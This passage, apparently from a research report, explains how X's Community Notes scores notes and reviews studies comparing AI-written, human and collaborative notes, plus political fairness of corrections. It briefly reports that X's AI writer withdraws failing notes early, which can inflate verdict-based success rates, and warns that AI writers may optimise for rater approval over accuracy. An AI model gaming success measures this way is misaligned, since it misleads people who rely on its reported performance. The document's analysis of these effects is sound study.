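| Two raters at −1 | 2 not helpful | 1 helpful, 1 somewhat helpful |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness score (i_n) | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Note A has eight helpful votes to Note B's five and a higher average, so it would have won under majority rule. But in the formula, viewpoint accounts for almost all of the variation in Note A's ratings. With a score of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5, Note A has a predicted rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the smaller one, which exactly matches the ratings they gave. Both groups liked Note B moderately, so viewpoint doesn't help to explain its ratings. The algorithm therefore attributes the approval to the note itself, and Note B passes the threshold.

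Nothing in the calculation refers to evidence, so a false note that both groups like gets a high score.

### Why few ratings give a low score

The algorithm chooses these numbers to bring its predictions close to the real ratings while keeping penalties on the numbers small. Each penalty is the square of the number multiplied by a constant, so it grows as the number moves away from zero. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with settings that match X's public code. They give the constant as 0.15 for leniency and helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoints.

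A fixed penalty pulls each note's score toward zero, but the penalty's effect shrinks as ratings accumulate. A note with no ratings therefore scores zero. If equal numbers of raters from each side rate a note, and their ratings average 0.45 higher than the formula would otherwise predict, the note's score is 0.45 × n / (n + 0.15), where n is the number of ratings. The score is 0.42 after two ratings, 0.44 after ten and 0.45 after a hundred.

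The pull is weak in this example, and a note could pass 0.40 with two ratings that happened to be favorable. X guards against this mainly by requiring minimum numbers of ratings. A note needs at least five ratings to enter the calculation, and a rater's ratings don't count until they have rated at least ten notes. The penalties also keep the estimated viewpoints of raters with short histories close to zero until they have rated more notes.

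The difference between the two constants matters more, because the algorithm penalizes explaining approval by a note's helpfulness five times as heavily as explaining it by viewpoint. Suppose the first five raters of a note are all at +1 and all call it helpful. Their ratings don't show whether they liked it because it was good or because it suited their viewpoint. The algorithm chooses the explanation with the smaller penalty, giving the note a viewpoint of 0.58 and a score of only 0.12. Another 50 helpful ratings from the same side would leave the score at 0.12, but a few from the other side would raise it quickly.

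This makes notes with one-sided support less likely to appear, as X intended. It also keeps an excellent note hidden if only one side has seen it.

Only some raters' votes count in the final calculation. Community Notes' guide for contributors describes a second round of scoring that includes only people with a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66. This means, roughly, that their early ratings matched a note's eventual status two times in three. People who have written notes must also have a reasonable record as writers. These requirements make it harder for a group of new or careless accounts to influence the outcome. However, the helpfulness score defines a good rater as someone who agrees with the result. A person who correctly objected to notes that everyone else approved would lose influence, even if they were the only rater who had opened the links.

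### Filters that can hold back a popular note

A score of 0.40 isn't always enough for a note to appear. X rejects notes whose viewpoint number is 0.5 or more in either direction, and Note A in the example would be at that limit. X also requires helpful ratings to outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. If raters who dislike a note keep choosing the same critical tag, the note may need a score of 0.50. Other versions of the model score notes on particular topics or with particular groups of raters.

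R Street describes another filter, labelled FIRM_REJECT, for notes whose early ratings are sharply divided by viewpoint. Even if a note has dozens of ratings, most of them positive, the filter keeps it from becoming Helpful when the support comes mainly from one side. X leaves the note in "Needs More Ratings" rather than marking it Not Helpful, so it has the same status as a note that nobody has rated.

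R Street points out that people on the other side may simply not have rated the note, as with the five early raters in the example, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean they disliked it. It is less clear whether such notes can recover. R Street first explains that X keeps them in the undecided category because raters with other viewpoints could still supply the missing support, but later treats them as notes that more ratings could not help. If the first account is right, an accurate note on a divisive subject could still appear after reaching a wider audience, whereas the second account gives it no chance.

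X publishes its code and data, so outsiders can check how it counts ratings. Chuai and colleagues ran the public code and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. In a simpler reconstruction by Andreou and Sirivianos, a randomly chosen Helpful note scored higher than a randomly chosen Not Helpful note 99.3% of the time. The figure fell to 88% when Helpful notes were compared with all other notes, presumably because many undecided notes have decent scores but too few ratings, or were stopped by one of the filters. The data don't show whether a rater read the source before rating the note.

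### The last wait before display

Under X's guide, as revised in March 2025, a note that meets all the requirements must wait at least 30 minutes before it appears, so that more ratings can come in. During that time, another model estimates whether the note is likely to lose its Helpful status later. The estimate is based on how many people from each side have rated the note, which tags they chose, whether the ratings arrived in a burst, and how raters have treated other notes on the same post. If many of those other notes have the tag "note not needed", for example, the post may not need a correction.

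When the model predicts that approval won't last, X can hold the note for up to 180 minutes. The model can delay a note but can't reject it. If the note still meets the standard after the wait, X shows it under the post.

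## How have AI-written notes fared with human raters?

Volunteers on X cast more than 1.7 million ratings on AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026. One study of such ratings found that AI notes reached the public less often than human notes, while another found that they did so twice as often. Both findings are correct for their own data, and they differ mostly because the studies compared AI notes with different sets of human notes.

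### A field test on flagged posts

Li and Bakker made the closer comparison. Their program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts that users had flagged. Volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and the other 783 had none. The analysis excludes notes by other AI writers and uses 108,169 ratings by 42,521 raters from X's public data.

The human notes were more likely to reach the public, with 18.0% gaining Helpful status compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. But raters also rejected more of the human notes, with 4.1% becoming Not Helpful compared with 1.1% of the AI notes. The average helpfulness scores were almost the same, at 0.24 for the human notes and 0.25 for the AI notes.

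Timing explains much of the gap in Helpful status. The program had to wait for users to flag a post. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, so raters had longer to find them. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. X's minimum of ten ratings probably matters more than the effect of few ratings on a note's score, which Li and Bakker stress, because 30% of the AI notes never reached that minimum, compared with 14% of the human ones.

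Among notes with at least ten ratings, human notes still became Helpful slightly more often than AI notes (20.9% against 18.7%). Among those with at least 30, the rates were about equal, at 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human notes. However, X's decision to display a note presumably brings it more raters, so selecting heavily rated notes partly selects successful ones. A cleaner check compared notes with similar exposure, using only those that the program and a volunteer had written on the same post within an hour of each other. Of these, 21.6% of 190 AI notes and 22.8% of 215 human notes became Helpful and reached the public, a difference that could easily be chance.

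### Letting the same people judge both notes

Different people may rate different notes on the same post, and some raters are more generous than others. Li and Bakker therefore kept only ratings from "common raters", people who had rated every note on a post. Suppose a post has two human notes and one AI note. Forty people rate the first human note, but only eight of them rate all three. The method keeps those eight people's ratings and discards the rest. Li and Bakker then reran X's scoring algorithm on the remaining 13,721 ratings, which covered 1,674 notes on 663 posts.

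The AI notes now had an average score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the AI notes' advantage was 0.019. That is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about a twentieth of the 0.40 that a note generally needs to become Helpful. With only about eight ratings per note left, 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have become Helpful, which is not a clear difference.

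Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these cases, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%.

Other methods gave both higher and lower estimates of the AI advantage. In a statistical model of all 108,169 ratings, the advantage was about 10 percentage points among politically neutral raters and smaller towards both political extremes. The estimate fell to about 7 points when the model allowed for differences between posts instead of between individual notes. Most of these ratings came from people who had not judged both kinds of note, so differences in who saw which note may account for part of the advantage. Li and Bakker also compared the scores that X had given to pairs of AI and human notes on the same post. The AI note scored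 higher in 52.3% of pairs, but posts with many notes supply many pairs, and the figure was 46.4% when each post counted equally.

Raters probably liked this program's notes about as much as human notes on the same posts, and perhaps slightly more. Even the common-rater method can't settle this completely, because nobody knows the order in which people read the notes. Someone who has just learned the facts from one note may judge the next one differently.

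Li and Bakker work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not at X, but they were testing a program they had built. They thank three members of X's Community Notes staff for discussions, and had earlier written the 2025 paper *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* with them. They have published their code and prompts, and anyone can download the ratings, so others can check the work.

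### Why another study found AI notes twice as successful

R Street's study covers every note in X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 and people wrote 392,451. 18.0% of the AI notes became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of the human notes. R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes with a final verdict (Helpful or Not Helpful) that were Helpful. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

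The results depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The table shows three measures for both sets of data. The middle column shows the hit rate that X uses to set each bot's daily allowance.

| | Helpful, as a share of all notes | Helpful minus Not Helpful, as a share of all notes | Helpful, as a share of notes with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field test, AI notes | 13.1% | 12.0% | 92% |
| Field test, human notes | 18.0% | 13.9% | 81% |
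| Seven months of X data, AI notes | 18.0% | 15.7% | 89% |
| Seven months of X data, human notes | 8.9% | 4.8% | 69% |

In the field test, the human notes do better on the first two measures and the AI notes do better on the third. The ranking changes because the third measure ignores undecided notes. Only 229 of the program's 1,614 notes got a verdict, and 211 of those verdicts were favourable. The program therefore looks excellent on the third measure, but mediocre if we also count the 1,385 undecided notes, which readers never saw.

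An AI writer can also raise its verdict success rate by withdrawing weak notes early, because a count of verdicts leaves those notes out. X's own AI writer withdraws notes that are doing badly, often before X can mark them Not Helpful. Miller and colleagues count these withdrawals as failures. It is unclear how many of the accounts in R Street's data withdrew notes early.

The choice of denominator can't fully explain the studies' disagreement, because they also differ on the share of all notes that became Helpful. Here, the choice of human notes for comparison matters more. The field test used human notes on posts that many users had flagged, and these succeeded twice as often as human notes in general. R Street's human notes could be about any post on X, including those that hardly anybody saw. Many dealt with cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly ignore, and 17.6% argued that a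 post was not misleading, a kind of note AI writers can't submit. The AI notes were all on posts that users had questioned. At least part of their lead must come from better chosen posts, which R Street did not adjust for.

In the field test, Li and Bakker's program did worse than the volunteers who wrote on the same posts, but it had a higher share of Helpful notes than 85% of individual human writers across X.

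Li and Bakker also tested a single AI program, whereas R Street pooled two dozen AI accounts, the busiest of which got 23.5% of its notes shown. Despite the twofold difference in success rates in R Street's data, the individual ratings were close. On AI notes, 66.0% of ratings were "helpful", compared with 62.8% on human notes.

An earlier CJR analysis, from November 2025, found that among notes with a rating, people judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, but R Street found that AI notes did better in every month. CJR did not publish the figures behind its comparison, and it had few AI notes to compare, since R Street counted only 1,749 for September and October combined.

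R Street declares no connection with X, but it has a political interest in the result. The study argues that Congress should not adopt European-style content moderation rules and should keep the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. It presents Community Notes as evidence for both positions.

### What raters praised and faulted

The two studies largely agree on what raters like and dislike about AI notes. The first two rows of this table show percentages of favourable ratings, and the rest show percentages of critical ones. The field test and seven-month columns are not directly comparable, because Li and Bakker counted "somewhat helpful" ratings among the critical ones and gave every post equal weight.

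| Tag | Field test, AI | Field test, human | Seven months, AI | Seven months, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2 | 51.2 | 59.2 | 53.6 |
| Unbiased language | 48.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 |
| Note not needed | 36.6 | 25.7 | 50.6 | 42.4 |
| Missing key points | 38.4 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4 | 26.7 | 28.4 | 39.2 |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 33.3 |
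| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
| Incorrect | 24.0 | 22.6 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

Raters had some reason to praise the sources. The program in the field test cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for volunteers, who most often linked to other posts on X. Li and Bakker looked up the cited sites in a directory that grades news outlets for reliability, and the program's sites had a higher average grade. But the directory covered only 58% of the program's links and 38% of the volunteers', and a link to X isn't necessarily a weakness. It may lead to the original version of a misused clip, and human notes that cited X got better ratings than other human notes. Raters can also approve of a Reuters link without checking that the article supports the note.

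The more neutral tone is easier for raters to judge because they can do it without research. AI notes drew fewer complaints about opinion and argument in both studies, especially in R Street's data. But style doesn't seem to fully explain the program's ratings. Its notes were longer than the volunteers' and harder to read, and when Li and Bakker allowed for length, reading level, tone and number of links, its advantage among neutral raters fell only from about 10 points to 9.

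R Street gives examples of rejected notes that were accurate but unnecessary. One correctly explained the origin of a meme character under a post that was just a joke. Another established that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Li and Bakker's program made similar mistakes with satire and opinion, even though it was instructed to check the replies for signs that people were treating the post as a joke, and to write nothing if unsure.

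A more cautious program would miss more posts that warrant a note. Of the posts that Li and Bakker's program skipped because they seemed to need no note, 7.8% later got a human note that became Helpful, as did 12.2% of those it skipped for lack of evidence. Volunteers wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in the second group, so evidence was apparently available to people who knew where to look.

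### Differences between topics and AI writers

In the field test, the AI advantage was largest on health (17 points among neutral raters) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (about 15). On AI-generated images and video it was only 3 points, which could be due to chance. Li and Bakker suggest that their program did best where authoritative sources are plentiful. That is plausible, but the ranking of topics is uncertain. The uncertainty range for health is about 7 to 27 points, and on posts with both kinds of note, the health estimate falls to 12 points and may reflect no real advantage.

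R Street found that AI notes became Helpful more often than human-written notes on every main topic, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%), war and conflict (13.2% against 7.1%) and celebrities and entertainment (22.2% against 11.2%). The widest gap was on satire and jokes (25.9% against 6.6%), which is surprising because raters often complained that AI notes mistook jokes for serious claims. This is probably because R Street sorted notes by the words in them, so the category includes notes that call a post satire but probably leaves out those that correct a joke as if it were serious.

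The findings on manipulated media also differ. R Street found that AI writers labelled 39.4% of the posts they wrote about as manipulated, three times the human rate, and took this as a sign that AI has a natural advantage in detecting altered pictures. But labelling more posts as manipulated doesn't show that the labels are right. Li and Bakker's program had no reverse image search or detection tool, and raters saw little advantage in its notes on AI-generated content.

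The AI writers' success rates vary considerably. In R Street's data, the seven busiest accounts each had a verdict success rate above 86%, while two others had rates of 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human average. Those two wrote only 318 notes between them, so they barely affect the total, but they had passed the same entry checks as the others.

In June 2026, X's own AI writer submitted 41% of all proposed notes and wrote 52% of those that became Helpful, according to Miller and colleagues, whose figures exclude collaborative notes. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful as everyone else's. Its lead over other AI writers was smaller, and when X's engineers compared notes with enough ratings, the lead was barely larger than chance would explain. The engineers acknowledge that they grouped all the other AI writers together and did not adjust for differences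 in cost or in the lists of posts each writer used.

The timing disadvantage that Li and Bakker's program faced has also changed. When X's AI writer and someone else both propose notes on a post, X's writer now has the first surviving note 60% of the time. Human notes may therefore be the ones losing ratings to earlier notes, and Li and Bakker's raw figures are no longer a good guide to who benefits from being first.

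### Approval is not accuracy

The number of AI notes shown on X depends on how many the bots submit as well as on how people judge them. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, cited that number in May 2026 when he told Indicator that people clearly value AI notes, "as shown by the growing number appearing on X". In R Street's data, AI accounts wrote 1,656 notes in October 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while the share that became Helpful stayed between 17.5% and 20.2%, so the growth came from the bots submitting more notes.

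The success rates are still good evidence that people who usually disagree find many AI notes helpful, but much weaker evidence that the notes are true. In both studies, critical raters chose the tag "incorrect" about equally often for AI and human notes. AI notes in R Street's data also had fewer critical ratings, so about 10% of all ratings on them included that tag, compared with 11% for human notes. This gives no sign that AI notes are less accurate, but raters only use the tag for errors they notice or think they notice.

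The commonly quoted figure for the accuracy of Community Notes predates AI note writers. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Matthew Allen and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, which examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is a strong result for human-written notes on a subject with plenty of published research, but it doesn't show how accurate AI notes are, or how accurate any notes are about an election rumour that started an hour ago.

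Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the accuracy of AI notes that X has shown to the public. CJR found numerous AI notes that were wrong or lacked crucial context, but the ones it describes never gained approval, and it did not estimate an error rate. Singh and colleagues had people check AI-written notes for errors, but those notes came from an experiment, not from X's public display. NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 midterms, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure counts missing notes and does not measure the accuracy of the notes on display.

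The gap matters more as AI writers get better at pleasing raters. X trained one of the two models in its own writer on what people had found helpful. One of the writer's filters does check evidence, by comparing a screenshot of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a picture or clip is out of context, one of those pages must contain exactly the same picture or clip. That could stop a mistake like the one about the "No Kings" footage. Miller and colleagues report how often notes from the whole system win approval, but not how often they are accurate.

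An outside group could carry out the missing audit, because X publishes its notes and their status. Fact-checkers would need a random sample of AI and human notes that had appeared under posts, including any that later lost their Helpful status. They should not know which notes a model had written. If the true error rate were around 3%, a sample of 400 AI notes would be enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. Checking the notes would take most of the work, because each one would need research that raters rarely have time to do.

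## Does human feedback make an AI draft better?

Raters of X's collaborative notes can tell the model what is wrong with its draft, and the model may rewrite it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from De and colleagues, who examined every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions covering 10,600 posts. Raters scored later versions higher than first drafts, but very few of these notes reached the public.

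### From request to locked note

At launch, only top writers, those with at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones, could request a collaborative note. Miller and colleagues report that only 3.5% of active human writers met X's criteria for top writers in June 2026.

The system fetches the post, its replies, any images or video and any existing notes, then Grok writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or are flagged by a model as likely inaccurate. If a draft fails, the system tries again, up to ten times.

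Volunteers then rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026) reports that suggesting changes at first required a "Writing Impact" of 2, a score people earn by writing notes that others find helpful. X later opened requests and suggestions to more contributors.

After the algorithm scores the draft, a model decides whether to write another version. The system readily replaces a Not Helpful note, but changes a Helpful one only for a strong reason, such as an inaccuracy. X tells contributors whether the model adopted their suggestions and why. Each new version has to collect ratings from zero because the scoring algorithm treats it as a new note. A note locks after two weeks without a change.

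### What volunteers ask for

Only about 10,600 of the 211,850 pieces of feedback were written suggestions, an average of one per post. De and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort them by purpose, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. They then used Grok 4.20, with a prompt from X's own code, to judge whether the next version had adopted each suggestion fully or in part. They could judge 7,004 suggestions this way, presumably the ones made before a later version was written.

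| What the suggestion does | Share of suggestions | How often the model adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a claim in the note | 40.1% | Relatively often |
| Comments on the program's rules or on whether a note is needed | 21.4% | Rarely |
| Adds context or asks for it | 15.7% | Relatively often |
| Criticises the sources | 7.3% | 37.7% |
| Expresses an opinion or moral judgment | 6.7% | 1.2% |
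| Objects to AI writing notes | 4.8% | 4% |
| Asks for changes to wording or layout | 4.1% | 31.3% |

The best suggestions gave the model information it could use. One rater wrote that a video was from October 2024, not 2026, and named the person who had filmed it. Another pointed out that a post seemed to confuse net worth with cash. One of the least useful suggestions asked why the note was defending a paedophile.

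De and colleagues classed 48.8% of suggestions as unverifiable, meaning that they contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because some suggestions need no evidence, such as a request to put the sources on a new line or a comment that a joke needs no note. Comments about rules, opinions, objections to AI and wording requests together made up 37% of all suggestions, so they probably account for most of the unverifiable ones.

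Comments on the rules or on whether a note is needed make up about a fifth of all suggestions, so their low adoption rate is more worrying. Rewriting can't fix an unnecessary note. It should be withdrawn, but the process that De and colleagues describe has no step for that.

### Do the notes improve?

De and colleagues scored every version with the first stage of X's public algorithm to measure improvement. On average, a note's last and best versions both scored higher than its first, by more than chance would explain. Individual notes' scores often fell before they rose. Notes with seven or more versions gained more over their lifetime than notes with two or three.

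The comparison with the best version is weak evidence, since the highest of several scores will tend to beat the first even if revision doesn't improve the text. The comparison with the last version is fairer, but luck can affect it too. A score based on a handful of ratings is partly luck, and the system is most likely to replace low-scoring versions. When a version scores low through bad luck, the next one will often score higher even if the text is no better. De and colleagues found that versions with lower scores gained more at the next revision, by 0.067 points for every 0.1 points lower they started. They suggest that these versions had more room for improvement, but luck would produce the same pattern.

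The effect of feedback is also hard to separate from the effect of time. A model that rewrites a note a day later can find evidence that did not exist when it wrote the first draft, and that evidence may improve the note more than the volunteers' suggestions do. Long chains of revision leave more time for new evidence to appear. X could separate the two effects by having the model write two new versions at the same moment, one with the suggestions and one without, and showing each to randomly chosen raters. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

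X's own AI writer revises notes without written suggestions, so it offers a rough comparison. If its first note on a post has not become Helpful, it tries again one hour and three hours after that note. Miller and colleagues report that in four weeks of June 2026 it submitted revised notes on 1,363 posts, and 5.7% of those posts got a Helpful note, compared with 7.9% to 10.5% for first attempts. First notes on these posts had already failed to win approval, so the lower rate doesn't show that the revisions were worse. It does suggest that rewriting a note without written suggestions seldom makes it Helpful.

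De and colleagues also looked at which suggestions came before the largest gains. They used 285 revisions in which the model had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. These are about one in thirty of the roughly 8,500 revisions in the data, and will mostly be on posts that attracted enough raters.

| What the revision involved | Associated change in score |
|---|---|
| Adopted comment on rules or need | +0.086 |
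| Adopted challenge to a claim | +0.085 |
| Adopted change to wording or layout | +0.081 |
| Suggestion from a rater with above-median activity | +0.037 |
| Suggestion from a politically extreme rater | −0.034 |

A gain of 0.085 is about a fifth of the 0.40 that a note generally needs to become Helpful. According to the paper's summary, challenges to the main claim help most, and the statistical evidence is strongest for those. But the estimated gains from wording changes and rule comments are about as large, and 285 cases are too few to rank the three. New context and criticism of sources also came with gains, though these could be due to chance.

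The analysis also cannot show that adopting a suggestion is better than ignoring it, because it leaves out revisions in which the model adopted none. The results for raters have the same limitation. Very active volunteers may give better advice, or they may choose posts where a better note is easy to write. The lower figure for politically extreme raters means that revisions involving them gained less than other revisions. It does not show that these raters made the notes worse.

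The model adopted suggestions more often when they contained checkable evidence, but such evidence did not predict a larger gain in score. This counts against the idea that feedback works by correcting facts. The sample may be too small to detect a difference, or raters may score a note higher for being clearer or less provocative, whether or not its facts have improved.

### Why so few reach the public

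Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone over the same period. It is unclear from the paper whether the 1.8% counts every version or only the best version on each post. Even if it counts every version, and every Helpful version was on a different post, only about 3% of the posts got a Helpful note, which is still far below the other two rates.

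The shortage of raters probably explains more of this than the quality of the writing does. The median collaborative note had five raters, even when De and colleagues counted everyone who had rated any version of it, compared with 12 for notes by AI alone and 23 for notes by people. Since a note generally needs ten ratings to become Helpful, at least half of the collaborative notes had no realistic chance of reaching that status, however good they were.

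Revision makes the shortage of raters worse. Of the people who rated a first version, 40.9% came back to rate the second, 30.5% the third and 21.7% the fifth. A person who disliked the first draft and suggested the right change may never see that the model made it. The new version then starts without that person's approval and needs ratings from other people, most of whom don't know what changed.

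The volunteers who do take part also differ from other raters. They had cast an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and 83.3% had earned the right to write notes themselves. X's algorithm also estimated that their viewpoints were further apart. The algorithm favors notes that people from opposing camps agree on, so support from five committed people on one side can do little to help a note.

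De and colleagues suspect that some contributors avoid these notes because they dislike AI, or because they think they have to write a suggestion as well as rate the note. Both explanations are plausible, but the data can't confirm them because people who stay away don't record why. The collaborative notes that did reach a verdict also took longer to do so, as might be expected when the text keeps changing.

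The posts themselves may be harder cases. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind. Perhaps the claims were difficult to check, hardly anyone saw the posts (which would also explain the missing raters), or other writers saw no need for a note. De and colleagues present this as a strength, because collaborative notes cover posts that other writers miss, and 65.9% of the posts with a Helpful collaborative note had no other Helpful note. The contribution was small in absolute terms, at about 230 posts in three months even on the generous count.

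Their main remedy is to carry ratings over from one version to the next. The algorithm could use the ratings of people who rated both versions to see how much opinion had shifted, then adjust everyone else's earlier ratings to match. X could also notify earlier raters of a new version. Carrying ratings over is risky because a revision can introduce a new mistake, and approval of the old text would then help publish it.

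### Who decides which objections count

Li and colleagues wanted humans alone to decide which notes appear. Collaborative notes technically follow that principle, since no version becomes public without raters' approval. But a person who finds a mistake can only request a correction, and a model from the same family as the one that wrote the draft decides whether the request is valid.

If anyone could edit the text, opposing camps could keep overwriting each other's versions, and someone would have to remove the insults. The model ignored nearly all of the insults and personal opinions, and unlike a volunteer moderator, it doesn't get tired of reading them.

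The adoption rates don't show whether the model rejected valid objections. It left more than 60% of the criticisms of sources unadopted. Some of those were surely mistaken, and others may have asked for sources that don't exist. A model could also make the opposite error and accept a confident objection that is false. De and colleagues did not judge whether the suggestions were correct, and they relied on Grok to decide whether Grok's system had followed them. TheyLchecked only the sorting by type against human annotators. About 1,400 suggestions contained links, few enough for a team of fact-checkers to review by hand and count how many valid objections the model had rejected.

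A contributor whose objection fails can still rate the note as not helpful or, if they have earned the right, write a rival note. Most people who rate collaborative notes have earned that right, but they seem to use it rarely, since three-quarters of these posts had no other note. Rating a note as not helpful can keep its mistake from the public, but it can't get the right information published.

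De and colleagues propose that X choose suggestions partly by which kinds have raised scores in the past, instead of relying entirely on a model's judgment. This would make the choice more predictable, but it would also tie the wording more closely to raters' approval. Based on current figures, a request to tidy the layout would count about as much as evidence that a claim is false.

X's Keith Coleman told Engadget at the launch that the feature was also a new way to make models smarter, through continuous learning from community feedback. If X trains on the suggestions its model accepted, any bias in what the model accepts could carry over into later drafts.

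### When people write and the machine objects

In the reverse arrangement, a person writes the note and a model criticises it. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) tested this with 893 people, each of whom wrote a note on a political post. GPT-4 then argued against the note, supported it or just restated it, and the writer revised the text. Another 1,354 people, all Democrats or Republicans, rated how helpful the notes were before and after revision.

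Notes that drew more on the feedback were more likely to be judged improved by both parties. Writers used counterarguments less than the other kinds of feedback, but the paper concludes that counterarguments helped most when writers did use them. Telling writers that the feedback came from a human expert instead of an AI made no clear difference.

Both parts of that conclusion call for some caution. Mohammadi and Yasseri measured use of the feedback by how similar in meaning it was to the revised note. Feedback that restates the note already resembles it, so a writer who changed nothing would seem to have accepted the feedback, while a writer who answered a counterargument well might seem to have ignored it. The advantage of counterarguments over support also came almost entirely from Republican raters, and the two were nearly equal among Democratic raters. Finally, writers chose how much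 to engage with the feedback, so more careful writers may have engaged more and also improved their notes for other reasons.

The experiment did not measure whether the notes became more accurate, and GPT-4 had no knowledge of recent events. The main attraction of the experiment's design is that the writer stays in charge and can dismiss bad objections. On X, people give the feedback, and their good objections may be dismissed. Mohammadi and Yasseri also describe an older design called Supernotes, in which a model combines existing human notes into a new one. In tests, people found the combined notes more helpful than the human ones, but the method requires volunteers to have already written notes about the post.

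People can help each other improve a note without any AI. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), 432 people wrote notes alone and then agreed on a joint version with a partner over chat. Experts rated the individual notes 2.9 out of 10 on average and the joint ones 3.4. Because everyone worked alone first, some of the gain may have come from making a second attempt, as may also be true of the revisions on X.

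The researchers also told a randomly chosen half of the pairs which party each partner supported, so this comparison is more reliable. Notes improved by 0.76 points when partners didn't know each other's politics and by only 0.16 when they did. Pairs from opposite parties improved notes on Republican posts more than two Republicans did (0.78 against 0.11), but mixing the parties made no clear difference on Democratic posts. Contributors to a collaborative note on X never have to agree on a wording, because all their suggestions go to the model. This spares them arguments, but it also means nobody has to answer an objection from the other side before the note goes back to the raters.

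## Is the review fair across political viewpoints?

People who call a system of corrections biased may mean that it examines one side's posts more closely, makes more mistakes about one side, uses wording that only one side would accept, or corrects one side more often. A system can be biased in some of these senses but not others. If one side posts more misleading material, a system with equal error rates for both sides will correct that side more often, unless it examines more of the other side's posts.

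### Four meanings of fairness

Equal scrutiny means posts that are equally likely to mislead and equally widely seen have the same chance of being examined, whoever wrote them. Equal error rates mean the checker misses the same share of each side's misleading posts and wrongly corrects the same share of each side's accurate posts. Acceptable wording means people on both sides regard a correction as fair, even if they dislike it. Equal numbers means each side receives the same number of corrections.

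Suppose a checker examines 1,000 posts from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 20% of the posts are misleading, compared with 10% in group B. In both groups, the checker corrects 80% of the misleading posts and mistakenly corrects 5% of the accurate ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 200 | 100 |
| Misleading posts corrected | 160 | 80 |
| Accurate posts wrongly corrected | 40 | 45 |
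| All corrections | 200 | 125 |
| Share of corrections that are wrong | 20% | 36% |

Group A receives 60% more corrections than Group B, but more than a third of B's corrections are wrong, compared with a fifth of A's. Each group therefore has a factually correct complaint, even though the checker is equally accurate about both. To equalise the totals by correcting B more, the checker would have to add 75 corrections. Only 20 of B's misleading posts remain uncorrected, so at least 55 of the new corrections would be wrong.

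The totals also don't show what caused the difference. If 10% of posts were misleading in both groups, but the checker examined 1,600 from A and 1,000 from B, it would again issue 200 and 125 corrections, but 36% of A's corrections would be wrong instead of 20%. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor has to know which posts the checker examined and whether its corrections were right.

### Why Republicans' posts attract more notes

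Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) made the best-known count of this kind in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. They analysed 218,382 English-language notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024, before X allowed AI note writers, and inferred each poster's party mainly from social connections. Republicans had written 60% of the posts with proposed notes and 70% of those with Helpful notes, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. When the researchers used only one of their two main methods for inferring party, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. Republicans' share of the posts with Helpful notes ranged from 64% on the economy to 82% on health.

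Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans on X share more misleading material, and they argue against two other explanations. One is that Republicans post more, but Democrats outnumbered Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the". The other is that Democrats dominate Community Notes and target their opponents. That could inflate the number of notes proposed on Republicans' posts, but the bridging algorithm should then reject many of them. Instead, 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts became Helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts.

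Research on politicians' links reached a similar result. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that the share of Republican politicians' links leading to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share was below 1% in both periods. Website ratings depend on the judgment of whoever compiles them, but Community Notes doesn't have that weakness, so the two findings support each other.

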